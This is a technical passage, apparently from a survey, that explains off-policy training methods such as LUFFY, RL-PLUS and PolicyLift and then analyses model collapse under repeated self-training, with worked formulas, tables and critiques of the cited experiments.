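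*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) recommends two general remedies for REINFORCE, the basic algorithm that weights replies in this way. One is to regularise the updates, which limits how far they move the model, and the other is to shape the training data, for example by changing how much each reply counts.

### LUFFY: setting the teacher's probability to 1

Developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt gets an *advantage*, which in its simplest form is its score minus the average score across all the attempts at that problem. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

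*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents LUFFY, a method that replaces one of the learner's eight attempts at a problem with a correct solution from a stronger teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. If the learner's seven attempts all fail, the teacher's solution has an advantage of 7/8 and each failure has an advantage of −1/8. If six of the seven succeed, the teacher's advantage is only 1/8. The learner therefore imitates the teacher mainly on problems it can't yet solve.

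Each token of the teacher's solution should have an importance weight, the learner's probability for that token divided by the teacher's. Computing the teacher's probabilities would take extra work, and the two models may divide text into tokens differently. Yan and colleagues set all the teacher's probabilities to 1, so each weight is the learner's probability $\pi$.

This has a large effect on rare tokens. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising a token's score slightly raises its probability at the rate $\pi(1-\pi)$, so that is how hard LUFFY's weight pushes on the score, before multiplying by the advantage. Ordinary imitation maximises $\log\pi$ and pushes at the rate $1-\pi$. To strengthen the push on rare tokens, Yan and colleagues replace the weight $\pi$ with

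$$f(\pi) = \frac{\pi}{\pi+0.1}, \qquad\text{which pushes at the rate}\qquad \frac{0.1\,\pi(1-\pi)}{(\pi+0.1)^2}.$$

| Learner's probability of the teacher's token | Ordinary imitation | Teacher's probability set to 1 | With reshaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

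Without reshaping, a token that the learner gives a 1% probability gets about a twenty-fifth of the push that a 50% token gets. Yet the unfamiliar tokens may be what the learner most needs from the teacher. With reshaping, the push is strongest for tokens with a probability of about 8%, but very unlikely tokens still get a much weaker push than under ordinary imitation.

Reshaping also preserves variety. Suppose the teacher continues a sentence with one token 90% of the time and another 10%. With the teacher's probability set to 1 and without reshaping, the objective is highest when the learner always picks the more common token, which exaggerates the teacher's preference. With reshaping, it is highest when the learner picks the common token 80% of the time and the other 20%. This fits what Yan and colleagues saw in training, where the learner's output lost variety much faster without reshaping.

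The value of 1 can't be accurate, since a model can't give every possible token a probability of 1. But with an accurate estimate, the learner would get no average push toward the teacher's solutions. Those solutions are all correct, so all the tokens in a solution have the same positive advantage. Under overlap, correct importance weights average 1 whatever the learner does, so the average push would be zero. LUFFY can train the learner because its weights don't correct for how often the teacher chooses each token.

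The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 problems. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of general and scientific knowledge.

| Training method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Ordinary imitation of the teacher | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on own attempts | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
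| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

The gain over reinforcement learning alone is 4.6 points in mathematics and 0.5 elsewhere. The paper's headline gains of 6.4 and 6.2 points come from comparisons with models that other groups trained. Yan and colleagues tried five values for the constant in $f$, and 0.1 scored best, at 50.1. The main result has the same score, so they seem to have tuned the constant on the test benchmarks, which would slightly inflate the method's score.

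With only the teacher's probability set to 1, the model scored 44.4, slightly worse than with no teacher. Reshaping raised the score to 47.8. Removing *clipping*, a standard limit on how far each update can move the model, from the learner's own attempts raised it further to 50.1. Neither change helped without the teacher's solutions. The paper's convergence theorem gives little support for the final method, because it assumes that clipping keeps the weights between fixed limits, and LUFFY doesn't clip the weights of the teacher's tokens.

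LUFFY was most useful for weak learners. When Llama-3.1-8B trained on a harder set of problems, its reward collapsed to zero under reinforcement learning on its own attempts, but it improved steadily with LUFFY.

The trained model also adopted much of the teacher's writing style. Yan and colleagues used the BLEU score, where 100 means identical, to measure how closely the wording of each model's solutions to 1,000 held-out problems matched DeepSeek-R1's. LUFFY scored 44.8, ordinary imitation 57.5, and reinforcement learning alone 8.8.

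### RL-PLUS: guessing the teacher's policy

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RL-PLUS*, also mix one teacher solution with the learner's own attempts, but they use a different weight for its tokens. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the learner's previous version and $\mu$ is the teacher, the weight is

$$w = \frac{2\pi}{\mu + \pi_{\text{old}}} .$$

Having $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in the denominator keeps the weight from becoming very large when the teacher's probability is tiny. If the learner hasn't changed since its previous version, the weight is at most 2.

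The teacher's probability is still missing, so Dong and colleagues replace it with an average of two guesses:

$$\hat\mu = \tfrac12\pi_{\text{old}} + \tfrac12 U ,$$

where $U$ is a uniform policy that gives every option the same probability. They prove that this average has the lowest expected squared error if the teacher is equally likely to be the learner's previous version or the uniform policy. DeepSeek-R1 is neither, so the proof gives no reason to think that the guess is close.

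Substituting the guess into the weight shows how little it depends on the teacher. For an unchanged learner that gives a token probability $p$,

$$w = \frac{2p}{\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 U + p} = \frac{4p}{3p+U} .$$

If $U$ is spread evenly over a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, it gives each token a probability of roughly 0.000007. The weight for any ordinary token is then about 4/3, regardless of the teacher's probability. For example, if the learner's probability is 0.2, the weight computed from the true teacher probability would be 0.36 when that probability is 0.9 and almost 2 when it is 0.001. With the guessed probabilities, it is 1.33 in both cases. Giving every token the same weight amounts to ordinary imitation with a slightly larger step, so it doesn't remove the teacher's preferences.

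The result is different if $U$ is large. In an appendix, Dong and colleagues simplify their analysis by setting $U = 1$. The weight is then $4p/(3p+1)$, which is 0.8 for a token with probability 0.5 and 0.04 for one with probability 0.01. This version would give rare tokens little weight, much as LUFFY does before reshaping. The paper defines the uniform policy over whole solutions but applies the weight to single tokens, and it doesn't give the value of $U$ used in training. Anyone reusing the method could look for that value in the published code.

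RL-PLUS also multiplies the advantage of each teacher token by $(1-\pi)^{0.5}$, so tokens that the learner already predicts well have less effect on the update. A token to which the learner assigns probability 0.99 keeps a tenth of its advantage, while one with probability 0.01 keeps nearly all of it.

With the same base model and kind of training data as LUFFY, RL-PLUS averaged 53.4 on the six mathematics benchmarks. On six programming and science tests, it averaged 48.8, compared with 44.9 for reinforcement learning alone and 35.4 for imitation followed by reinforcement learning. It also had the highest mathematics average on three other base models. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 29.1, compared with 20.2 for imitation and 17.2 for reinforcement learning alone.

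The weight's contribution to this is less clear. Removing the factor for familiar tokens lowered the average from 53.4 to 50.9. Dong and colleagues also report a drop to 45.5 without the weight, but that version's scores are identical to those of reinforcement learning without a teacher on all six benchmarks, so the comparison shows the value of the teacher's solutions rather than that of the weight.

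Other versions kept the solutions and changed the weight's denominator. The average was 41.7 with the learner's previous version as the denominator, 44.6 with a teacher probability of 1, and 47.5 with the guess $\hat\mu$ alone. If $U$ was close to zero, the first and last of these weights would be about 1 and 2 for an unchanged learner, and the full RL-PLUS weight would be about 4/3. Constant factors like these seem unlikely to change the score by up to nine points, so perhaps $U$ was larger or the runs differed in other ways.

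### Objectives without importance weights

Large training systems have a milder version of the same problem. Writing long solutions takes time, so by the time a solution is ready for training, the model may be dozens of updates ahead of the version that wrote it. Importance weights can correct for this, but they become noisy as the versions drift apart. Sakhi and colleagues analyse methods that drop the weights and maximise

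$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[A\,\log\pi(a \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{2}\left(\log\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)}\right)^2\right],$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the old version.

The penalty keeps training from lowering the probability of failed replies without limit. The expression for one reply, taken alone, is highest when $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}) = A/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a failed reply with an advantage of −0.25 becomes $e^{2.5} \approx 12$ times less likely, and its probability falls no further.

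The probabilities of all the replies must also add up to 1. Writing $\rho$ for the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, Sakhi and colleagues show that the solution satisfies

$$\log\rho + \tau\rho = \frac{A}{\beta},$$

where $\tau$ is the number that makes the total come out right. If $\tau$ is zero, the ratio grows exponentially with the advantage, as in the standard theory of penalised reinforcement learning. If it is positive, large ratios are much smaller than that, which is the "pessimism" in the paper's title. If it is negative, they are even larger than the exponential rule would make them, and small errors in the advantage can change them greatly.

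Suppose the old version solves a problem 10% of the time and $\beta = 0.1$. Under the exponential rule, the target solves it 99.96% of the time. With the advantage that Sakhi and colleagues recommend, $\tau$ is about 1.5 and the target solves it 56% of the time. The smaller increase is useful if the successes came from a few lucky attempts or a faulty checker, because the model relies on them less.

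The choice of baseline decides the sign of $\tau$. A method called OAPL uses a baseline designed to make $\tau$ exactly zero. But it estimates that baseline from a small group of replies, and Sakhi and colleagues prove that this typically makes $\tau$ negative. In practice, OAPL's developers calculate the baseline with a much larger value of $\beta$ than they use in the penalty. This brings the baseline close to the group's plain average and makes $\tau$ positive, which would explain why the method works better than its theory suggests. Sakhi and colleagues propose a simpler rule for a reply with result $r$ in a group with average $\bar r$:

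$$A = r - \bar r + \beta .$$

This guarantees that $\tau$ is at least 1.

They tested the rule by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with four attempts per problem. With replies from a version 32 updates old, they set $\beta$ to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Their rule was stable at all three values, while OAPL's output lost its variety and its scores fell when $\beta$ was small. With replies 128 and 256 updates old, their rule was also more stable than OAPL and scored higher. However, the OAPL in these tests used the same $\beta$ for the baseline and the penalty. The experiments support the theory about the sign of $\tau$, but they don't show that the new rule beats OAPL as its developers run it.

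These objectives have no importance weights, but they still require the old policy's probabilities, because the penalty contains $\log\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)$ for every reply in the data. Sakhi and colleagues can compute this term because the old policy is a recent version of their own model. A developer using replies from an unknown model would have to guess it.

Errors in the estimate of $\log\pi_{\text{old}}$ act like false rewards. If the estimate is too low by $\delta$, the effect on training is the same as subtracting $\beta\delta$ from the reply's advantage. Underestimating each token's probability by 1% gives $\delta \approx 10$ over 1,000 tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$, this lowers the advantage by 1, as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. With $\beta = 0.001$, it lowers the advantage by only 0.01, but the penalty then does little to keep the model close to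 the old policy. Without the penalty, training reduces to weighted imitation, and it keeps lowering the probability of any reply with a negative weight.

### PolicyLift: sampling from the old system

A developer who can still run the old system can also use PolicyLift, even without access to the system's weights or probabilities. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) presents this three-stage method, which still uses the old system to generate replies and changes only which of those replies people receive.

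**Sorting the logged replies into a few types.** PolicyLift trains an encoder $g$ that assigns each reply one of $K$ codes, which might correspond to styles or strategies. The encoder and an outcome model $\hat r$ train together to minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(r_i - \hat r(x_i, g(a_i))\bigr)^2 + \lambda_1\sum_{c=1}^K D(P_c, P) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\Vert\,\text{uniform}).$$

The sum of squared errors is small when the codes help predict results. The distance $D(P_c,P)$ compares the inputs that received code $c$ with all inputs, so it penalises codes that the old system used mainly for certain inputs. On the help desk, it would penalise reply length because most short replies went to easy questions. The last term compares the code frequencies $\hat p$ with an even split, which discourages rare codes.

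**Choosing the best type for each input.** The developer fits an outcome model to the codes and uses it to train a policy $\pi_C(c \mid x)$ that picks a code. The policy may pick only codes that the old system produces for that input with probability at least $t$. This enforces overlap for types of reply, which is far easier to achieve than overlap for exact texts.

When a new input arrives, the code policy picks a code. The old system then writes replies until the encoder assigns that code to one of them, and the user receives that reply. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the user receives an ordinary reply from the old system instead.

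If there is no limit on attempts, the probability of reply $a$ with code $c$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x) = \pi_C(c \mid x)\,\mu(a \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_C(c \mid x)}{\mu_C(c \mid x)}\,\mu(a \mid x),$$

where $\mu_C(c \mid x)$ is the old system's probability of producing code $c$. Within each code, the replies are exactly as common as they were under the old system. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that a policy's true average result is therefore the same whether one calculates it from codes or from the replies people receive. Any real improvement in the choice of codes carries over in full.

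This guarantee would not hold if a different model wrote the replies. If long replies succeed more often in the log, that is true of the old model's long replies, and another model's might be worse.

In the earlier example, PolicyLift could treat A and B as two codes and choose B every time. The success rate would be 75%, compared with 57% for imitating successes. The old system's preference for A would then affect only the number of attempts needed to produce a B, which averages five. On the help desk, "always long" would take an average of five attempts for an easy question and 1.25 for a hard one. With a limit of ten attempts, about 11% of easy questions would end with an ordinary reply, most likely a short one.

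Schweisthal and colleagues report that their method consistently improves on the old policy in synthetic and real text-generation tasks. The theorem concerns the true value of each code, but the developer has only an estimate from the log. The method assumes that no hidden information influenced both the old system's choices and their results. The old system must also still behave as it did when it produced the log, so changing its system prompt or temperature would weaken the guarantee.

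PolicyLift selects among replies the old system can write, so it can't produce one better than the best of them. The formula also prevents any reply from becoming more than $1/t$ times as likely as before. If $t$ is 0.05, a reply that the old system gave once in 10,000 tries can appear at most once in 500. PolicyLift also keeps the old system's preferences among replies that share a code. If B replies come in a clear and a confusing version, and the old system usually wrote the confusing one, PolicyLift will do the same unless the encoder gives the two versions different codes.

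The old system also has to stay in service, because it writes every reply. A developer who no longer has the old model could train an imitation of it on the log and draw replies from that instead. But the imitation's replies might differ from the original's within each code, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

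## Repeated training on a model's own output

The methods so far train one new policy on an old one's output. In practice the cycle often repeats. The new model answers questions, and some of its answers enter the next model's training set. This is *self-training*, and researchers call the deterioration it can cause *model collapse*.

Repeated training on a model's own output can change that output through two processes. In *sampling loss*, rare kinds of text disappear because every training set is a finite sample. In *compounding selection*, a mild preference in how people or programs choose the data grows stronger with every round. A remedy for one process may do little about the other.

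### Sampling loss

Suppose a phrase makes up 0.1% of a model's output. A sample of 1,000 phrases will lack it with probability $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$. If the next model copies the frequencies in its training set, it gives a missing phrase a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. A phrase that survives still changes in frequency by chance. Averaged over many repetitions of the whole process, including those where the phrase is lost, its frequency stays at 0.1%. But with 1,000 samples per round, the phrase has disappeared in about 73% of repetitions after five rounds and 84% after ten.

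Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made this argument well known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They show that such a model eventually produces a single phrase, and that each phrase's chance of being the one that remains equals its original frequency. They also prove a version for a bell curve refitted each round to a fixed number of its own samples. The curve's spread shrinks to zero, while its expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

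The main experiment fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. Each model then wrote continuations for 64-token blocks of the original articles, and the next model trained on those continuations. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity on real test text from 115 to 34. Models trained on generated text instead had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher. When each round kept a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly, although those models also trained for ten passes instead of five.

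The experiment did not isolate sampling loss, because the models generated their continuations by beam search, which looks for the most probable text instead of sampling at random. Every round therefore also favoured common phrasing.

### Keeping earlier data

In most early studies, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that old text usually stays on the web when new text arrives. They compared replacing old data with keeping it in linear regression, where they could calculate the error exactly.

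Let the true relation be $y = x \cdot w^* + \text{noise}$, and let every round produce $T$ data points with the same inputs. A fit to one round's data returns the coefficients that generated the data, plus an error $e_i$ from that round's noise. These errors are uncorrelated, and each one alone would produce a test error of

$$s = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1},$$

where $d$ is the number of coefficients and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise.

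If new data replace old data, each model inherits its predecessor's coefficients and adds a new error:

$$w_n = w_{n-1} + e_n = w^* + e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n .$$

The test error is then $ns$, which grows without limit.

If the data accumulate, $w_n$ is the average of the separate fits to all $n$ batches. The first $n-1$ fits average to $w_{n-1}$, and the newest is $w_{n-1} + e_n$, so

$$w_n = \frac{(n-1)\,w_{n-1} + (w_{n-1} + e_n)}{n} = w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n} .$$

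Each new error now counts for only $1/n$ of its size, and the test error is

$$s\left(1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,s \approx 1.64\,s .$$

A developer could also discard the old data but generate a larger set each round, with $nT$ points in round $n$. The sum then no longer contains squares, and the error grows slowly but without limit.

| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
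|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.00 s |
| 10 | 10 s | 2.9 s | 1.55 s |
| 100 | 100 s | 5.2 s | 1.63 s |
| 1,000 | 1,000 s | 7.5 s | 1.64 s |

Language models behaved similarly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they replaced the previous training set with each model's stories, the loss on test stories rose for every model. When they added the new stories to the previous set instead, the loss stayed level or fell. The models still got worse, though more slowly, when the training set grew to the same size but left out the original stories, so the larger quantity of data does not explain the result.

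Accumulation worked less well for a model that drew faces. Its error kept creeping up, and it stopped drawing details such as glasses.

### What a bounded error leaves unsettled

Later work disputes how reassuring this is. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when developers mix real and generated data. It also cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse.

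Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count an error as collapse only if it grows without limit. A stricter standard compares the model with one trained on the same amount of real data. After 100 rounds in the regression example, the accumulated set has $100T$ points and the error is $1.63s$. With $100T$ real points, the error would be about $s/100$, some 160 times smaller. Accumulation keeps the error bounded, but adding the 99 generated batches still made the model worse than training on the first real batch alone.

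Papers also disagree about whether accumulation is necessary. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds no extra benefit from it when sample sizes grow each round, and favors ordinary retraining because stored data take up memory. In the regression example, the need for accumulation depends on how fast the generated sets grow. With steady growth, the error is unlimited, as in the table's third column, but if each set is twice as large as the last, the error stays below $2s$ without any old data. Consistent with this, *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) concludes that simple models collapse unless the data grow fast enough or the developer retains them.

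New human text also keeps arriving on the web. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study this case for a bell curve. Each round adds a batch in which a share $\alpha_t$ comes from the current model and the rest from the true distribution. Nobody can tell which is which, and all the data remain in use. For batches of equal size, they prove that the fitted curve converges to the true one exactly when

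$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{1-\alpha_t}{t} = \infty .$$

Any constant share of real data, even 1%, meets this condition. A share that shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$ also meets it, but one that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ does not.

Convergence can still be very slow. If less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error of the estimated mean falls in proportion to $1/t$, as it would with only real data. If the generated share $\alpha$ is above half, the error falls in proportion to $t^{-2(1-\alpha)}$. With 90% generated data, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many with only real data.

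Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. This is true when a phrase is missing from a closed loop, because the loop has no source that could restore it. But with a steady supply of real data, the bell curve recovers regardless of what happened in earlier rounds.

### Compounding selection

Even unlimited samples would not prevent selection. Suppose a filter keeps reply $a$ with probability $k(a)$ and the next model reproduces the kept data perfectly. Each round is then a case of the reward-weighted imitation described in the last section, and after $n$ rounds

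$$p_n(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,k(a)^n}{\sum_b p_0(b)\,k(b)^n} .$$

Suppose a model starts out giving two types of answer equally often, and the same filter accepts 60% of type A answers and 40% of type B answers in every round. Each round of training on the accepted answers multiplies the odds of A by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. After five rounds the odds are $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$ to 1, so A makes up 88% of answers. After ten rounds they are 58 to 1, and A makes up 98%.

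A developer may introduce a filter without meaning to, for example by sampling at a temperature below 1. At 0.9, a choice's frequency rises from 60% in the first model to 67% after five rounds and 76% after ten. This may be why Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw faster deterioration at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1 when they replaced the data.

Fresh data can stop the growth. Suppose half of each training set is new, unfiltered data in which A and B are equally common. If A's current share is $p$, its next share is

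$$p' = \frac12 \cdot \frac12 + \frac12 \cdot \frac{0.6\,p}{0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p)} .$$

The share stops changing when $p' = p$, which simplifies to $p^2 + 0.25p - 0.5 = 0$. The positive solution is 0.593, so A's share levels off at about 59%.

### Curation optimises the curators' preference

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses filtering in which people choose the outputs they like. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four images for each request. The user enlarges a favourite, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images.

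In their model, people see $K$ outputs and choose output $x$ with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ measures how much they like it. When $K$ is very large, the next model's distribution is $p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}$, which is the filter formula with $e^{r}$ in place of $k$. After $t$ rounds it is

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)} .$$

This is also the target of reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty of strength $1/t$. A developer who only retrains on popular outputs is therefore training the model to please the curators, without fitting a reward model. The pull towards the starting model weakens every round. The effect is smaller when curators choose from fewer outputs, because an output chosen from $K$ options can become at most $K$ times as common in one round. In the example of A and B, choosing between pairs would raise A from 50%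 to 55% in one round instead of 60%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that when each round of training uses only curated data, the average reward rises to its maximum and all variation in reward disappears. The final model produces only the part of the first model's output that the curators liked best. This may suit the curators but not people with different preferences. Ferbach and colleagues note that the documentation of one such dataset describes its curators as mostly Western, educated and affluent.

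They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. In each of ten rounds, a model generated 50,000 images, a simulated curator selected 2,500, and the model retrained on those. When the curator preferred images that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes, the model ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. In another run, the curator preferred images that the classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever the category. The categories still became increasingly unequal in size, because the classifier's confidence was higher for some than for others. When two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the categories stayed roughly equal and the reward rose before levelling off.

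*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model against people who deliberately chose misleading examples.

### Code models reviewing their own code

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tested review filters on four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of the programs, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps.

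Two of the rules did not depend on the model. One accepted programs that compiled, and the other rejected short or repetitive ones. Two other rules used the model's judgement. One kept the quarter of programs that were most predictable to the model, and the other kept the quarter for which the model most favoured the word "good" over "bad". For the best rule of each kind, the table shows the percentage of attempts that passed the tests in HumanEval+, a programming benchmark.

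| Model | Before | No review | Independent rule | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model ended well below its starting point under every rule. The paper concludes that stable self-training needs outside verification, but the scores do not show this. Self-review did best for three of the four models. On another benchmark, MBPP+, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did better with no review than with either of the reported rules.

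The independent rules were also weak, because none tested whether a program gave the right answer. For Qwen2.5-Coder, 90% of accepted programs ran with the compile check, up from 33%, but a program that runs can still be wrong. The main comparison also doesn't include a model trained for as long on human-written code, so some of the loss may come from the fine-tuning itself.

The paper's theoretical argument against self-review is sounder. If a model gives all the programs it tends to write the same acceptance probability, that probability cancels out of the filter formula, and training proceeds as if there were no filter. Song and colleagues observed part of this pattern, as the model's scores for its own programs rose while their correctness fell. But rising scores do not prove that the filter had stopped working, because it always kept the highest-scoring quarter, and the ranking within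 the batch could still carry information.

### Bias in generated biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, asked whether self-training strengthens associations between gender and occupation. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies, split equally among 28 professions, and then ran five rounds of training on biographies the model generated. It generated them either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real biography ("seeded") or after seeing three real examples ("few-shot"). In the recursive version, each round continued training the latest model, while in the restarted version, each round trained the same early model afresh on the latest text.

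In the bias test, the model chose between the right profession for a biography and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The bias score is the squared difference between its accuracy on men's and on women's biographies in each profession, averaged across professions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Training | Bias gap after round 1 | Highest gap | Gap after round 5 | MMLU after round 5 |
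|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only (start) | – | – | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| Recursive, seeded | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Recursive, few-shot | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6 |
| Restarted, seeded | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1 |
| Restarted, few-shot | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3 |

In all four versions, the gap widened in the first round, when MMLU scores had hardly changed. Proskurina and colleagues therefore propose a widening gap as an early warning of collapse. The professions mostly drifted toward existing stereotypes, with *nurse* becoming more strongly female and *professor* more strongly male, as expected if selection were compounding. The temperature of 0.9 could have contributed to this drift.

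The evidence for a steady increase is weaker. In the recursive few-shot version, the gap ended almost where it started, and by then the model's MMLU score was no better than guessing. Training on the human biographies had already raised the gap from 10.3 to 13.2, so the first-round increases of 2.7 to 4.3 are not much larger than the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. On a separate test of stereotyped sentences, the score started at 57.8% and ended between 55.6% and 61.6% across the four versions.

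The paper also reports that perplexity improved while bias grew. In the recursive seeded version, for example, perplexity fell from 16.1 to 10.6. But the paper measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so the fall shows that the generated biographies became more predictable, which is a symptom of collapse.

### Several models in one loop

Models also train on each other's output. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) show in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that when models do this, extra curation can make a model worse by its own users' standards.

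One experiment trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, with simulated users who preferred warm colours for one and cool colours for the other. Half of each training set was real images and half was curated output, some of it from the other model. The experiment compared the system, once it had settled, with a version that gave the warm-colour model 2,000 more curated images per round. When no more than 30% of that model's generated data came from the other model, the extra images raised its score for warm colours. In a setting with a larger share, where many of the added images came from the cool-colour model, they lowered it.

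This result is convincing but narrow. A test with two small language models, one for summaries and one for paraphrases, showed no such reversal. Each model's score on its own task hardly changed, perhaps because each trained only on the kind of text the other handled.

Zhang and colleagues also give a two-variable example in which curation pushes a model in the right direction but the interaction between the two models reverses the effect. With the numbers they chose, though, repeated retraining would never reach the balance point they analyse, because one component of any deviation from it would grow by a factor of 1.64 with each pass through both models. Their larger simulation offers better support, since more curation of one model lowered the other's score when the two were strongly linked.

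*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows that models in a network of any shape can also grow alike without curation. Suppose one model's real data average 0 and another's average 1, and each model trains half on its own real data and half on the other's output. Their averages settle at 1/3 and 2/3, so two thirds of the original difference disappears.

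### Why an unknown filter can't be reversed exactly

If a developer knew the filter, they could weight each surviving reply by $1/k(a)^n$ and recover the original proportions. The trouble is that the final data depend only on the product $p_0(a)\,k(a)^n$, and many combinations give the same product. If 88% of answers are of type A after five rounds, any of these histories could be true:

| Original share of A | Filter's acceptance of A and B |
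|---|---|
| 50% | 60% and 40% |
| 70% | 56% and 44% |
| 88% | Equal |

The developer can't distinguish between them by collecting more output from the latest model, but can by comparing samples from two successive generations, if filtering was the only cause of change from one to the next. If A rose from 50% to 60% in one round, its odds rose by a factor of 1.5, which is the ratio of the acceptance rates. For a language model, the developer would first have to group replies into types.

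Small errors in the estimated ratio compound with each round, as the filter's effect does. If the true ratio is 1.5 and the developer uses 1.4, after ten rounds they will estimate A's original share at 67% instead of 50%.

Even when the filter is known exactly, it can leave too little data to work with. After ten rounds, a sample of 1,000 answers has about 17 of type B, each of which needs a weight of 58, so the effective sample size is only about 67. If the filter rejected some type of answer every time, or the type vanished through sampling loss, the sample has no examples of it to weight.

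### Comparing the remedies

The next table shows the effect of several remedies on the filter that accepts A at 60% and B at 40%. The calculations assume unlimited samples, to isolate the effect of selection. In the second row, each new batch is the same size as the original data.

| Training data | Share of A after 5 rounds | After 10 | After 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest filtered output only | 88% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
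| All earlier data plus the latest filtered output | 64% | 69% | 83% | 100% |
| 10% fresh, 90% filtered | 80% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| 50% fresh, 50% filtered | 59% | 59% | 59% | 59% |

Retaining the original data therefore works well against sampling loss but only partly against selection, because the original data become a smaller share of the total each round while the filter keeps shifting the data in the same direction. The resulting drift is slow enough that a developer who planned only a few rounds might accept it.

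**Fresh data** stops the drift at a level that depends on its share of the training set, but it has to be free of the filter's preference. New text from the web may include the same models' most popular output, and classifiers that identify a text's source become unreliable once the text has been rewritten. Fresh data also supplies new facts, which stored text cannot.

**Preserved samples from early generations** can replace fresh data when none is available. Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing in the first model's output also keeps the loop close to its starting point, provided that the curated share is below $1/K$, which is a quarter for a choice among four images. In the table, 50% preserved output would have the same effect as 50% fresh data, because the first model produced A and B equally often. But preserved samples also carry the first model's mistakes, and a small archive would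 lack that model's rare replies. The samples take little storage, and a developer can also use them to estimate the filter.

**Outside verification** changes what the loop selects for. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, so $k$ is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Since $1^n = 1$ and $0^n = 0$, ten rounds of filtering have the same effect as one. Filtering removes the wrong answers and leaves the correct ones in their original proportions, so it doesn't favor one correct method over another.

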